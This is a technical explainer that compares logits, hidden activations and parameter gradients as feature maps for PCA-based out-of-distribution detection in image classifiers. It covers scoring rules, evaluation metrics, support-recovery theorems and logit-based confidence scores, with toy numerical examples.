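# Choosing the feature map for spectral out-of-distribution detection: logits, hidden activations and gradients compared

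## What a spectral out-of-distribution detector does

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine-learning model's training data do not cover. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. A classifier with ten classes divides a total probability of one among them for any picture, so a network whose classes are animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a mountain as a ship or a deer, and it can give that wrong label a high probability. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, call such confident wrong predictions "silent failures". Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, name driving, medical diagnosis and finance as settings where such overconfidence is dangerous.

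Inputs like the training data are in-distribution (ID) and the rest are out-of-distribution (OOD), but papers define the boundary differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines it by label. A car is OOD for a classifier of animals, while a blurry dog is ID because "dog" is still the right answer. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) counts an input as ID only if the model can classify it correctly, so a dog too blurred for the model to recognise is OOD. Benchmarks mostly use labels, which are easier to check, so a detector that flags the blurred dog as OOD can score lower on them.

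A detector is added to a trained classifier and scores how unusual each input is. A spectral detector turns the input into a vector and measures how much of that vector lies outside a subspace that ordinary data occupy. "Spectral" refers to the spectrum of a matrix, its set of eigenvalues, which most of these detectors use to find the subspace. Seleznova and colleagues describe the method as choosing a feature map, the function that turns inputs into vectors, and then running principal component analysis on the vectors. Principal component analysis is a standard statistical method, and the detectors differ in their choice of feature map.

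### Three vectors from one image

ResNet-50, for example, is a fifty-layer image network whose usual version sorts images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet-1K dataset. It takes in a colour image as roughly 150,000 pixel values and transforms them layer by layer until the last hidden layer outputs 2,048 numbers. These numbers, called the penultimate activations and written z below, amount to a compressed description of the image.

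The final linear layer, or head, turns that description into one raw score per class, called a logit. The logits are Wz + b, where W is a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns and b is a vector of 1,000 constants. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities. Mapping 2,048 numbers to 1,000 loses information, because z can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit.

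The third vector is the parameter gradient. The detector takes a single number that depends on the network's output, such as the largest logit, and computes, for each weight, how fast that number would change if the weight changed slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes this for all the weights in one backward pass, but the detector doesn't update them. For ResNet-50, the gradient has about 25.6 million entries.

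The gradient depends on which single number is differentiated. Training uses a loss that compares the prediction with the true label, but a detector in use has no true label. Some gradient detectors therefore differentiate an output, and others differentiate a loss against a made-up target, typically the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. Many also use gradients from only a few layers, since a gradient has one entry per weight and the head of ResNet-50 alone has about two million weights.

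Plain principal component analysis needs a square table with one row and one column per entry of the vector. The table has a million cells for the logits and about four million for the activations, and both are easy to handle. For the full gradient it has more than 600 trillion, so every gradient-based detector must avoid building the full table.

### From the covariance matrix to the principal subspace

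Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) was among the earlier papers to apply it to the hidden layers of deep networks for out-of-distribution detection, and the procedure has changed little since. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes it for penultimate activations as follows.

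Run the N training images through the network and collect their vectors z₁, …, z_N. Compute the mean μ and subtract it from each. Then form the covariance matrix

S = (1/N) ∑ᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

whose entry in row j and column k records how far the j-th and k-th activations rise and fall together. (Fang and colleagues leave out the factor 1/N, which rescales the eigenvalues and does not affect the directions.) The eigenvectors of S are perpendicular directions in the activation space, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the training data along it. Sort them by eigenvalue, keep the top q, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix U. Their span is the principal subspace, and UUᵀ is the matrix that projects any vector onto it.

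The number of directions to keep is a matter of judgement. A common rule is to keep the fewest directions that cover a fixed share of the total variance; Seleznova and colleagues use 99% by default. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, Ndiour and colleagues found that only 29 of 512 directions were needed to cover 99.5% of the variance in the outermost layer they examined.

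A network with only two activations shows how the procedure can detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose four training images give the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The mean is (2.5, 2.5), and all four entries of the covariance matrix equal 1.25. One eigenvector points along the diagonal, with eigenvalue 2.5, and the other is perpendicular to it, with eigenvalue 0. The principal subspace is the diagonal line through the mean. Now a new image gives the activations (4, 1). Both values occur in the training data, but not in this combination. Subtracting the mean leaves the vector (1.5, −1.5), which is perpendicular to the diagonal.

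### Two scores and a threshold

There are two standard ways to put a number on "sticks out". The older one is the length of the part that the projection loses, which the literature calls the residual or the reconstruction error:

e(x) = ‖(z − μ) − UUᵀ(z − μ)‖.

A large residual means an unusual input. The other is the projection ratio, the length of the part that survives divided by the length of the whole:

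s(x) = ‖UUᵀ(z − μ)‖ / ‖z − μ‖.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and here a low value means an unusual input. It is the cosine of the angle θ between the vector and the subspace. Some papers use the squared score, which ranks inputs in the same order.

By Pythagoras, the residual is e = ‖z − μ‖ · sin θ, so it depends on both the angle and the length of the vector, whereas the projection ratio depends only on the angle. In the two-activation example, suppose one input lies 10 units along the diagonal from the mean and 1 unit across it, and another lies half a unit along and 1 unit across. Both have a residual of 1, so a detector based on the residual gives them the same score. A detector based on the ratio separates them, because their projection ratios are 0.995 and 0.45. The ratio is not always the better choice, because the length it ignores sometimes carries useful information about the input.

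Papers also differ in where they put the origin. Some subtract the training mean, some use the raw vector, and some shift the origin to a point where the head's constants b drop out. Shen and colleagues rescale every vector to length one before subtracting the mean. These choices matter because the ratio is an angle measured from the origin, so moving the origin changes it.

The detector needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The standard method sets it using only ID data, at the value where a large proportion of ordinary inputs, usually 95%, pass. This method needs no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a classifier was not built for. It also fixes the false alarm rate in advance, so a detector set to pass 95% of ordinary inputs wrongly flags one in twenty.

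### AUROC, FPR95 and the distance of the OOD data

Researchers test a detector by mixing held-out ID images with images from another dataset and checking how well the scores separate them. The two most common measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of 95%, while a perfect detector gets 100% and 0%.

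Suppose twenty ID images have residuals of 1 through 20, and five OOD images have residuals of 4.5, 16.5, 18.5, 23 and 30. The first OOD image outranks 4 of the ID images, the next two outrank 16 and 18, and the last two outrank all 20. That makes 78 of the 100 possible OOD-ID pairs correct, so the AUROC is 78%. For FPR95, the threshold has to accept 19 of the 20 ID images, so it falls between 19 and 20. Three of the five OOD images fall below it and are also accepted, so the FPR95 is 60%.

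The same detector thus looks respectable on one measure and poor on the other. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, while FPR95 uses one threshold and depends heavily on the few most extreme ID images. Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. If 10,000 ID images arrive together with ten OOD images, this detector raises about 500 false alarms and catches four of the ten OOD images.

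FPR95 can also be misread, because papers differ on which class is positive. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) counts ID inputs as positive, which yields the definition above. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, counts OOD inputs as positive but still sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs are accepted. If OOD inputs are positive and FPR95 is read literally as "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", it becomes a different quantity, the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, the detector would have to catch all five OOD inputs, which requires a threshold below 4.5 and flags 16 of the 20 ID inputs, or 80%. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

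All these numbers depend on which OOD data the test uses, so benchmarks separate near-OOD from far-OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group because both, like CIFAR-10, contain pictures of specific objects. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The team removed more than a thousand Tiny ImageNet pictures and a similar number of scene pictures because they overlapped with the ID classes.

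The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD is less clear with ImageNet-1K. Its thousand classes are so varied that there is no obvious way to call a new category near or far, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. That is reasonable for grading difficulty, but it makes "near-OOD is harder" true by construction. It also produces disagreements. Zhang and colleagues count iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as far-OOD, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near-OOD. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measure the distance between datasets with CLIP, a separate model that places images and text in a common space, and group them with a clustering algorithm. By that measure, the house-number dataset SVHN is at middle distance from CIFAR-10 and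 far from Tiny ImageNet. Because near and far describe a pair of datasets, a "far-OOD" score is hard to interpret unless both are named.

### Distance methods, confidence scores and the detectors to come

Spectral detectors are related to distance methods and confidence scores. Distance methods also learn from ID vectors, but they measure how far a new vector is from known points. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the spread of the data in each direction, while nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to individual training examples. In the two-activation network, an image with activations (40, 40) lies exactly on the diagonal, so its residual is 0, its projection ratio is 1, and a spectral detector accepts it. But its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is more than thirty standard deviations. (The usual nearest-neighbour detector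 would also accept the image, because it first rescales vectors to length one.) Confidence scores, such as the largest softmax probability, use only the network's output for the current input and fit nothing to ID vectors. These categories overlap. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, which gives most weight to the low-variance directions that a PCA residual also counts, and several detectors multiply a spectral score by a confidence score or add the two. The software library documented in pytorch-ood's *Detectors* groups methods by input rather than by geometry, so it lists Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and the subspace-based ViM together as feature-based methods.

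Some detectors take their subspace from the head's weights instead of the variance of the data. They use a singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks the directions in activation space by how strongly W acts on them. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which introduced the detector ActSub, stresses that there is no theoretical reason for low-variance directions to coincide with directions that have little effect on the classifier. Other detectors use the curvature of the loss, a measure of how sharply the loss changes as the weights move. The table also includes three detectors that use no subspace, for comparison.

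| Detector | Feature map | Source of the subspace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | Logits | None | Largest logit |
| Energy | Logits | None | Logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits |
| PCA | Penultimate activations | PCA on ID activations | Residual length, in some versions divided by vector length |
| Kernel PCA | Penultimate activations after a non-linear map | PCA on the mapped ID activations | Residual length |
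| ViM | Penultimate activations and logits | PCA on ID activations, origin shifted to cancel b | Rescaled residual length, minus the energy term above |
| NECO | Penultimate activations | PCA on ID activations | Projection ratio, optionally times the largest logit |
| Null-space analysis | Penultimate activations | Null space of W | Share of the vector's length inside the null space |
| ActSub | Penultimate activations | SVD of W | Cosine similarity to training activations in the directions that matter least to W, combined with energy |
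| GradNorm | Loss gradient, head only | None | Sum of the gradient's absolute values |
| GradOrth | Loss gradient, head only | SVD of ID activations | Length of the projection |
| Projected gradients | Parameter gradient | Mean gradient of each class, taken directly as a direction | An existing detector's score on the shortened vector |
| GradPCA | Parameter gradient of an output | PCA on the mean gradients of the classes | Projection ratio |
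| SCOD | Parameter gradients of the outputs | Leading eigenvectors of a curvature matrix, by random sketching | Gradient size, discounting directions that the training data pin down |
| Sketched Lanczos score | Parameter gradients of the outputs | Leading eigenvectors of a curvature matrix, by the Lanczos algorithm with sketching | Residual length |

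## What a feature map must satisfy for subspace detection to work

A subspace test works only if ID inputs map into a subspace and OOD inputs map outside it. Seleznova and colleagues formalize this requirement in theorems that hold for any feature map, including logits, activations and gradients. One theorem gives a condition that guarantees a single input is OOD, and another gives a condition that must hold for the detector to find any OOD inputs.

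### Recovering the support of the ID data

Nobody knows the distribution of OOD inputs, so a detector cannot flag inputs by checking whether they are likelier under that distribution than under the ID distribution. Seleznova and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem: for any detector and any ID distribution, there is an OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than chance.

To prove this, suppose ID and OOD inputs are equally common, and the detector flags a share a of the ID inputs and a share d of the OOD inputs. Its error rate is ½(1 + a − d). If the OOD distribution is unrestricted, it can lie entirely where the detector accepts inputs, so that d = 0. The usual threshold flags 5% of ID inputs, which makes the error rate 52.5%.

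This theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it allows the OOD distribution to be identical to the ID distribution, in which case no detector could tell them apart. Other results exclude that case. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems, but finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the task can be impossible even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap. Any finite sample fits infinitely many ID distributions, and some of them leave room for OOD inputs between the sample points. The task becomes learnable if a gap of known width τ separates the two kinds of input, because a detector can then accept every point within τ of a training example and reject the rest. So a detector has to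 assume something about the geometry of the data. Spectral detectors assume that ID feature vectors lie in a flat subspace.

Seleznova and colleagues drop the OOD distribution and define the task as recovering the support of the ID distribution. The support is, roughly, the set of inputs that the ID source can produce. Formally, x belongs to it if every neighbourhood of x has positive probability. The ideal detector flags everything outside the support. They justify this definition by arguing that, under the two-distribution view, a change in the OOD distribution can turn the same image from ID to OOD even though the classifier's prediction for it stays the same. The drawback is that the support doesn't distinguish an image that turns up once in a billion draws from the most typical photograph.

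### A network with three activations

A toy network with three penultimate activations and two equally common classes illustrates the theorems. Every ID image of class 1 gives the activations (2, 0, 0), and every ID image of class 2 gives (0, 2, 0). The head has no bias terms, and the rows of W are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), so the logits are (2, −2) for class 1 and (−2, 2) for class 2. The third activation is always zero in ID data and has no effect on the logits.

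OOD image A gives the activations (2, 0, 2), which match class 1 except for a strong third activation. Its logits are (2, −2), exactly those of class 1. OOD image B gives the activations (1.1, 0.9, 0), close to an even blend of the classes. Its logits are (0.2, −0.2), so its top logit is 0.2 instead of 2.

For the gradient, differentiate the winning logit with respect to W. Each logit is one row of W multiplied by the activations, so the gradient has the activation vector in the winning class's row and zeros in the other row. Written out as six numbers, the gradients are:

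- Class 1: (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- Class 2: (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0)
- Image A: (2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0)
- Image B: (1.1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0)

### A certificate that an input is OOD

Let h be the feature map and let S = E[h(X)h(X)ᵀ] be the uncentered covariance matrix of the features over ID inputs X. The range of S is the smallest subspace that contains h(X) with probability 1. Seleznova and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that if h is continuous at x and h(x) has any component outside this range, then x lies outside the support of the ID distribution, so a projection ratio below 1 proves that x is OOD.

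The proof runs as follows.

1. Split h(x) into its projection onto the range of S and a remainder v. By assumption v is not zero.
2. S is symmetric, so anything perpendicular to its range lies in its null space. Hence Sv = 0.
3. It follows that vᵀSv = 0. But vᵀSv is the average of (v·h(X))² over ID inputs, and an average of squares is zero only if v·h(X) is zero for practically every ID input.
4. At x itself, v·h(x) equals ‖v‖², which is positive. By continuity, v·h stays above half of that value throughout some small neighbourhood of x.
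5. If x were in the support, this neighbourhood would have positive probability, and the average in step 3 would be positive. That is a contradiction, so x is outside the support.

For activations in the toy network, S is a diagonal matrix with entries 2, 2 and 0, so its range is the plane of the first two activations. Projecting image A's activation vector onto this plane leaves the remainder v = (0, 0, 2). The product v·h is 0 for both kinds of ID image and 4 for A, so A is OOD. A's projection has length 2 and its whole vector has length √8, so the ratio is 0.71.

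The theorem holds whatever the shape of either distribution, and it applies to one input at a time. But it supports no conclusion about inputs that lie in the plane. Image B is one of these, so its activation ratio is 1 and the theorem can't be used to classify it.

The gradient does certify B. The ID gradients span only the first and fifth entries, and B's gradient has 0.9 in the second, so its ratio is 1.1/√2.02, or 0.77. B mixes evidence for both classes. The activation plane contains every such mixture, but in the span of the ID gradients, the winning class's row contains only directions that come from that class's own images. The gradient of the winning logit jumps from one row to the other where the two logits tie, so it fails the continuity condition there, and the theorem does not cover an input exactly on that boundary.

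### When a subspace test detects nothing

By Theorem 4.5, subspace detection can work only if the rank of S is smaller than the dimension of the space spanned by the feature vectors of all possible inputs. The range of S always lies inside that space, so if the two have the same dimension, they are the same space, and projecting onto it changes no feature vector. Every input then has a ratio of 1, and no threshold can separate them.

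The logits of the toy network fail this condition. The two rows of W are negatives of each other, so the logits of any image have the form (t, −t) and lie on one line, which the ID logits already span.

| Feature map | Rank of S | Dimension spanned by all inputs | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Gradient of the winning logit | 2 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

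A subspace test on the logits therefore detects neither image. A detector that uses the top logit would still detect B, because B's top logit is 0.2, compared with 2 for ID images. But no detector that uses only logits can detect A, because A's logits match those of class 1 exactly. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of all logit-only detectors, since they receive only the part of the activation vector that the head uses.

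The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Activations meet it in the toy network, where their rank is 2 and their dimension is 3, yet the detector still misses B. An ideal feature map would send every ID input to one vector and every OOD input to a second vector perpendicular to it. (Seleznova and colleagues' best-case example sends OOD inputs to zero instead, which leaves the ratio undefined at 0/0.) Such a map would already be a perfect detector, so the example illustrates the goal but not how to reach it.

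### Why B escapes, and what would catch it

B's activations lie on the straight line between those of the two classes. Any subspace that contains both end points contains the whole line through them, so no linear test on the activations can exclude the points in between. De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo analysed this problem in *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels* (2012), well before such tests were used with deep networks. They use kernels, which are functions that give the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors. A kernel "separates" a set if, for every point outside it, some linear function of the features is zero on the whole set and non-zero at that point. The plain inner product separates a line through the origin but not a segment of that line, because a linear function that is zero on the segment is zero on the whole line.

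Their main result is stronger than Theorem 4.1. If the kernel separates the support and all feature vectors have length one, then an input is in the support if and only if its projection ratio is 1. The Abel kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖/σ), separates every closed set. The more popular Gaussian kernel, which squares the distance, does not, because its functions are so smooth that one that is zero throughout a solid region must be zero everywhere. With σ = 1 on the toy activations, the Abel kernel gives A a ratio of 0.14 and B a ratio of 0.34, so it detects both.

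This power requires more data. The feature space of the Abel kernel has infinitely many dimensions, and the small eigenvalues of the estimated matrix are unstable, so De Vito and colleagues filter them out and loosen the filter as the sample grows. Under extra assumptions, they bound the error in the squared ratio. Even in the best case, the bound shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/3), where n is the number of examples, so halving the bound takes more than eight times as many examples. A kernel on activations also can't recover information the network has discarded, so if an OOD image and an ID image produce the same activations, no such kernel can tell them apart.

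### Allowing for estimation error

The true matrix S is an average over the whole ID distribution, and a detector has only an estimate of it. Let e be the size of the error, measured as the largest amount by which it can stretch a unit vector. Suppose S has rank C, the number of classes, and let L be its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The detector projects onto the top C eigenvectors of the estimate. Theorem 4.2 states that x is certainly OOD if its squared projection ratio is below

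1 − 2e/(L − e).

The squared ratio computed with the estimated subspace differs from the true one by at most the distance between the two projection matrices. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how eigenvectors change when a matrix changes, bounds that distance by 2e divided by the gap between the eigenvalues the detector keeps and those it drops. The dropped eigenvalues are zero in S and at most e in the estimate, so the gap is at least L − e, and Theorem 4.1 then gives the certificate.

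A squared ratio cannot be negative, so the bound is useful only when it is positive, which requires L − e > 2e, or L > 3e. If L is below e, the formula gives a number above 1, but the derivation no longer holds because the gap may have closed. For two subspaces of equal dimension, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. Davis–Kahan then gives e/(L − e), so L > 2e would be enough.

In the toy network, L is 2 for both activations and gradients. Image A has a squared ratio of 0.5, so Theorem 4.2 certifies it only if e is below 0.4. For B's gradient, the squared ratio is 0.60, so e must be below 0.33.

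Problems with more classes are harder. The eigenvalues of S add up to the average squared length of the feature vectors, so L is at most that average divided by the number of classes. Halving the estimation error e takes about four times as many training images. Nobody can compute e exactly, because that would require the true S. In practice, detectors use the standard 95% threshold, which does not provide a certificate for inputs that score below it.

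### Real covariance matrices

The exact test of Theorem 4.1 fails on real data, in opposite ways for activations and gradients. A training set usually has far more images than a network has penultimate activations, and slight noise gives every direction some variance. The estimated covariance therefore has full rank, and the test accepts everything. With full gradients, the test flags nearly everything. A ResNet-50 gradient has about twenty times as many entries as ImageNet-1K has training images, so the estimated matrix cannot have full rank, and almost any new ID image will have a gradient with some component outside the matrix's range.

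Practical PCA avoids both outcomes by keeping the high-variance directions and tolerating small departures from them, but it gives up the guarantee. Suppose one ID image in 10,000 in the toy network has a third activation of 2 or −2, with either sign equally likely. The third eigenvalue becomes 0.0004, and a rule that keeps 99% of the variance drops that direction. Treating the dropped variance as the error e in Theorem 4.2 gives a bound of 0.9996, and image A, at 0.5, falls far below it even though A is now an ID image. The bound fails because the theorem assumed that the true covariance had rank 2, and its rank is now 3.

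How close real covariances come to low rank depends on the data. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured this with ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets, each from a single visual domain such as tissue slides or satellite images. They used effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one. It equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and adding many tiny eigenvalues barely changes it. On six datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. It was about 13 times the number of classes on the garbage dataset and about 62 times on the rock dataset, because images within one class varied so much. Users can check how well the low-rank assumption holds on their ID data before they choose a detector.

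### Whether OOD inputs leave the subspace

ID data cannot show whether OOD inputs map outside the subspace, and the theory gives the least guidance on this point. Yang and colleagues argue that the training that makes ID activations low-rank also makes detection harder. When every training image shares a sensor and a style, those properties do not help distinguish the classes, so training does little to make the network represent them. The network suppresses the corresponding directions for all inputs, including OOD inputs that differ from the training data in those properties.

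The toy network shows why even partial suppression is a problem. Suppose training shrinks the third activation a hundredfold, so that A gives (2, 0, 0.02). Theorem 4.1 still certifies A because the component is nonzero. But A's squared ratio is 0.9999, so Theorem 4.2 now allows a covariance error of only about 0.0001.

The measurements fit this account. In 38 of 40 train-test splits, OOD activations had a longer component outside the dominant subspace, on average, than ID activations did, so there was a signal to detect. Yet the standard networks could still accept more than half of the OOD images, even when these came from a different domain. Yang and colleagues then trained the networks to keep some of the variation that DINOv2, a model trained without labels on varied images, represents outside the class directions. Effective rank rose in 39 of 40 splits, and the FPR95 of ViM, which scores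 the PCA residual together with the logits, fell by an average of 10.8 points on images from other domains. A lower ID rank leaves more dimensions outside the subspace, but these help detection only if OOD activations extend into them.

Whether a feature map sends OOD inputs outside the subspace also depends on the kind of OOD input. Using DINOv2's own features, the team found an FPR95 of about 1% for images from other domains and 81% for unseen classes from the same domain. A claim that a feature map separates OOD inputs in this way therefore needs to specify the kind of input.

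*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a related objection to feature-based detectors in general. These detectors test whether an input's features are far from the training features, which is a different question from whether the input is OOD. When the answers differ, the detector makes errors that a better score on the same features cannot remove. Only a few feature dimensions help separate ID from OOD inputs, and a model usually cannot identify them without OOD examples. *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) reports that useful signals often lie in the low-variance directions that PCA discards. Because ID data vary slightly along these directions, a component there does not prove that an input is OOD, but a large one is still evidence that it is.

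Seleznova and colleagues use the two requirements to rank the feature maps. They reject logits because ID logits tend to fill their whole space. They expect penultimate activations to have low rank, but doubt that OOD inputs reliably leave the subspace, since an attacker can construct images whose activations imitate ID ones. They favour gradients, which in well-trained networks also lie near a low-dimensional subspace, but in a much higher-dimensional space, so an OOD gradient is less likely to fall inside the subspace by chance. This last step is plausible but unproven, because the extra dimensions help only if OOD gradients have components in them, which the theorems do not establish.

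### Subtracting the mean

The theorems use raw feature vectors, while the GradPCA algorithm subtracts the mean first. Theorem 4.1 still applies after this subtraction, because a continuous feature map minus a fixed vector is still continuous. S is then the ordinary covariance matrix.

Centring makes the exact test stricter. The raw vectors of the toy ID images span a plane, but after subtracting the mean (1, 1, 0) they span only the line along (1, −1, 0). An image with activations (4, 0, 0) points in the same direction as class 1, so its raw ratio is 1, but its centred ratio is 0.89. Centring lowers image A's activation ratio from 0.71 to 0.58, while B's stays at 1 because B lies on the line between the classes. With centred gradients, A and B both score 0.58. However, centring an input close to the mean leaves a very short vector, and a small amount of noise can completely change its direction.

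In a larger departure, GradPCA fits its subspace to the mean gradient of each class instead of to individual gradients. This makes no difference in the toy network because all images of a class are identical. In a real network, images of one class differ, so an ordinary ID gradient can have a component outside the span of the means.

### Outside the support but correctly classified

Seleznova and colleagues define in-distribution inputs as those the model classifies correctly, so by definition the model misclassifies any input outside the support. But the detector computes its covariance from training images, and a model can correctly classify many images that are unlike any in its training set.

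Suppose class 1 is dogs, the third activation responds to snow, and none of the training photographs contain snow. A photograph of a dog in the snow then produces image A's activations. Theorem 4.1 correctly certifies that the photograph lies outside the support of the training data, and the head, which doesn't use the third activation, correctly labels it a dog. If a photograph of a wolf in the snow produced the same activations, it would get the same certificate, but the dog label would be wrong.

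## Energy and maximum logit: detectors that read the logits

A subspace test on logits fails the rank condition, but other kinds of detector use logits with some success. They reduce an input's C logits to a single measure of the classifier's confidence and flag the input if that measure is low.

### Three confidence scores

Write l₁, …, l_C for the logits of one input. The standard scores are:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): maxₖ exp(lₖ) / ∑ⱼ exp(lⱼ)
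- Maximum logit: maxₖ lₖ
- Energy score: log ∑ⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline in 2016. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, replaced it with the maximum logit, and Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced the energy score. (They define energy with a minus sign, so that unusual inputs have high energy.)

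Suppose a classifier knows three classes, husky, malamute and airliner, and a photograph of a teapot gives the logits (3, −1, −2). The exponentials are 20.09, 0.37 and 0.14, which add up to 20.59. The MSP is 20.09/20.59, or 0.98, the maximum logit is 3, and the energy score is log 20.59, or 3.02. Here is the teapot beside two ID images:

| Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
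| Airliner (ID) | (−3, −5, 8) | 1.00 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Husky that resembles a malamute (ID) | (5, 4, −9) | 0.73 | 5 | 5.31 |
| Teapot (OOD) | (3, −1, −2) | 0.98 | 3 | 3.02 |

MSP ranks the husky as the most unusual of the three, while the other two scores correctly pick the teapot. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped MSP on large problems because, when a dataset has many similar classes, the softmax splits the probability among them and an ordinary image gets a low MSP. On a network trained on the 365 scene categories of Places365, replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%, while on CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.14 points. Much of the Places365 gain came from computer-generated blobs. On photographs of unseen scene categories, AUROC rose from 61% to 64%.

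The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by exactly −log MSP, which lies between 0 and log C, so the two scores are almost equal when the prediction is confident. MSP varies little among confident predictions, but the energy score can vary widely. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

Energy does not always outperform MSP. With SVHN as the OOD data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, switching from MSP to energy cut FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% on Liu and colleagues' network. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) used the same datasets with a different network in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and the switch raised FPR95 from 25.8% to 35.2%.

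None of these scores fits a subspace. More recent detectors refine the scalar score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the maximum logit with some of the next largest. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts the mean ID logit vector before computing energy, because some classes get higher logits than others on all ID data. PCA uses the same centring step, but *TriScore* does not go on to compute principal components.

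### Why PCA has little to discard

Seleznova and colleagues argue against spectral detection on logits. Training pushes the logits of each class towards a one-hot vector, with a large entry for the right class and small ones elsewhere. The C one-hot vectors are linearly independent, so ID logits span the whole logit space, and no direction outside their subspace remains for separating OOD inputs.

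The argument is right about exact rank, but PCA can discard slightly more from real logits because the logits of related classes rise and fall together. If every class had the same spread and no two classes were related, the eigenvalues would be equal, and a rule that keeps 99% of the variance would discard almost nothing. With real logits, a direction that contrasts husky with malamute has less variance than one that contrasts dogs with aircraft, so approximate PCA would discard the husky-malamute direction first. But that direction is necessary for telling the two breeds apart, and there is no particular reason for OOD inputs to stand out along it.

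### The sum of the logits barely moves

The one-hot picture is also inaccurate, because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on differences between logits and so doesn't specifically require one-hot vectors. The following derivation shows that the logits of a typical classifier can vary in only C − 1 dimensions, not C.

1. Let p be the vector of softmax probabilities for a training image and y the one-hot vector of its label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y. Both vectors sum to 1, so the entries of the gradient sum to 0.
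2. The gradient with respect to W is (p − y)zᵀ, where z is the activation vector. Its rows therefore sum to the zero vector.
3. Gradient descent subtracts multiples of such matrices from W. The sum of W's rows, call it r, stays where it was at the start of training.
4. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, shrinks r too, and the loss gradient never replenishes it.
5. The logits of any input sum to r·z plus the sum of the biases b. If r is close to zero, this sum is nearly the same for every input.

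Steps 1 to 4 follow Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020). In *Neural Mechanics*, they derive the result from the fact that adding the same constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax output. They tracked the entries of r while training a VGG-16, an older image network, on Tiny ImageNet, and the entries decayed exponentially, almost exactly as predicted.

The decay can be slow. With their learning rate of 0.1, batches of 256 images and 100 epochs, a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves about 68% of the initial r, while 0.001 leaves about 2%. But r starts small. If the initial weights are independent and random with mean zero, the average of the C logits is typically √C times smaller than a single logit, or about 32 times smaller for 1,000 classes.

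The derivation assumes softmax cross-entropy with targets that sum to one, and plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient separately, so step 3 does not hold for it. The derivation also fails for classifiers that give each class its own yes-or-no loss, and it does not guarantee a small r if r was large when training began.

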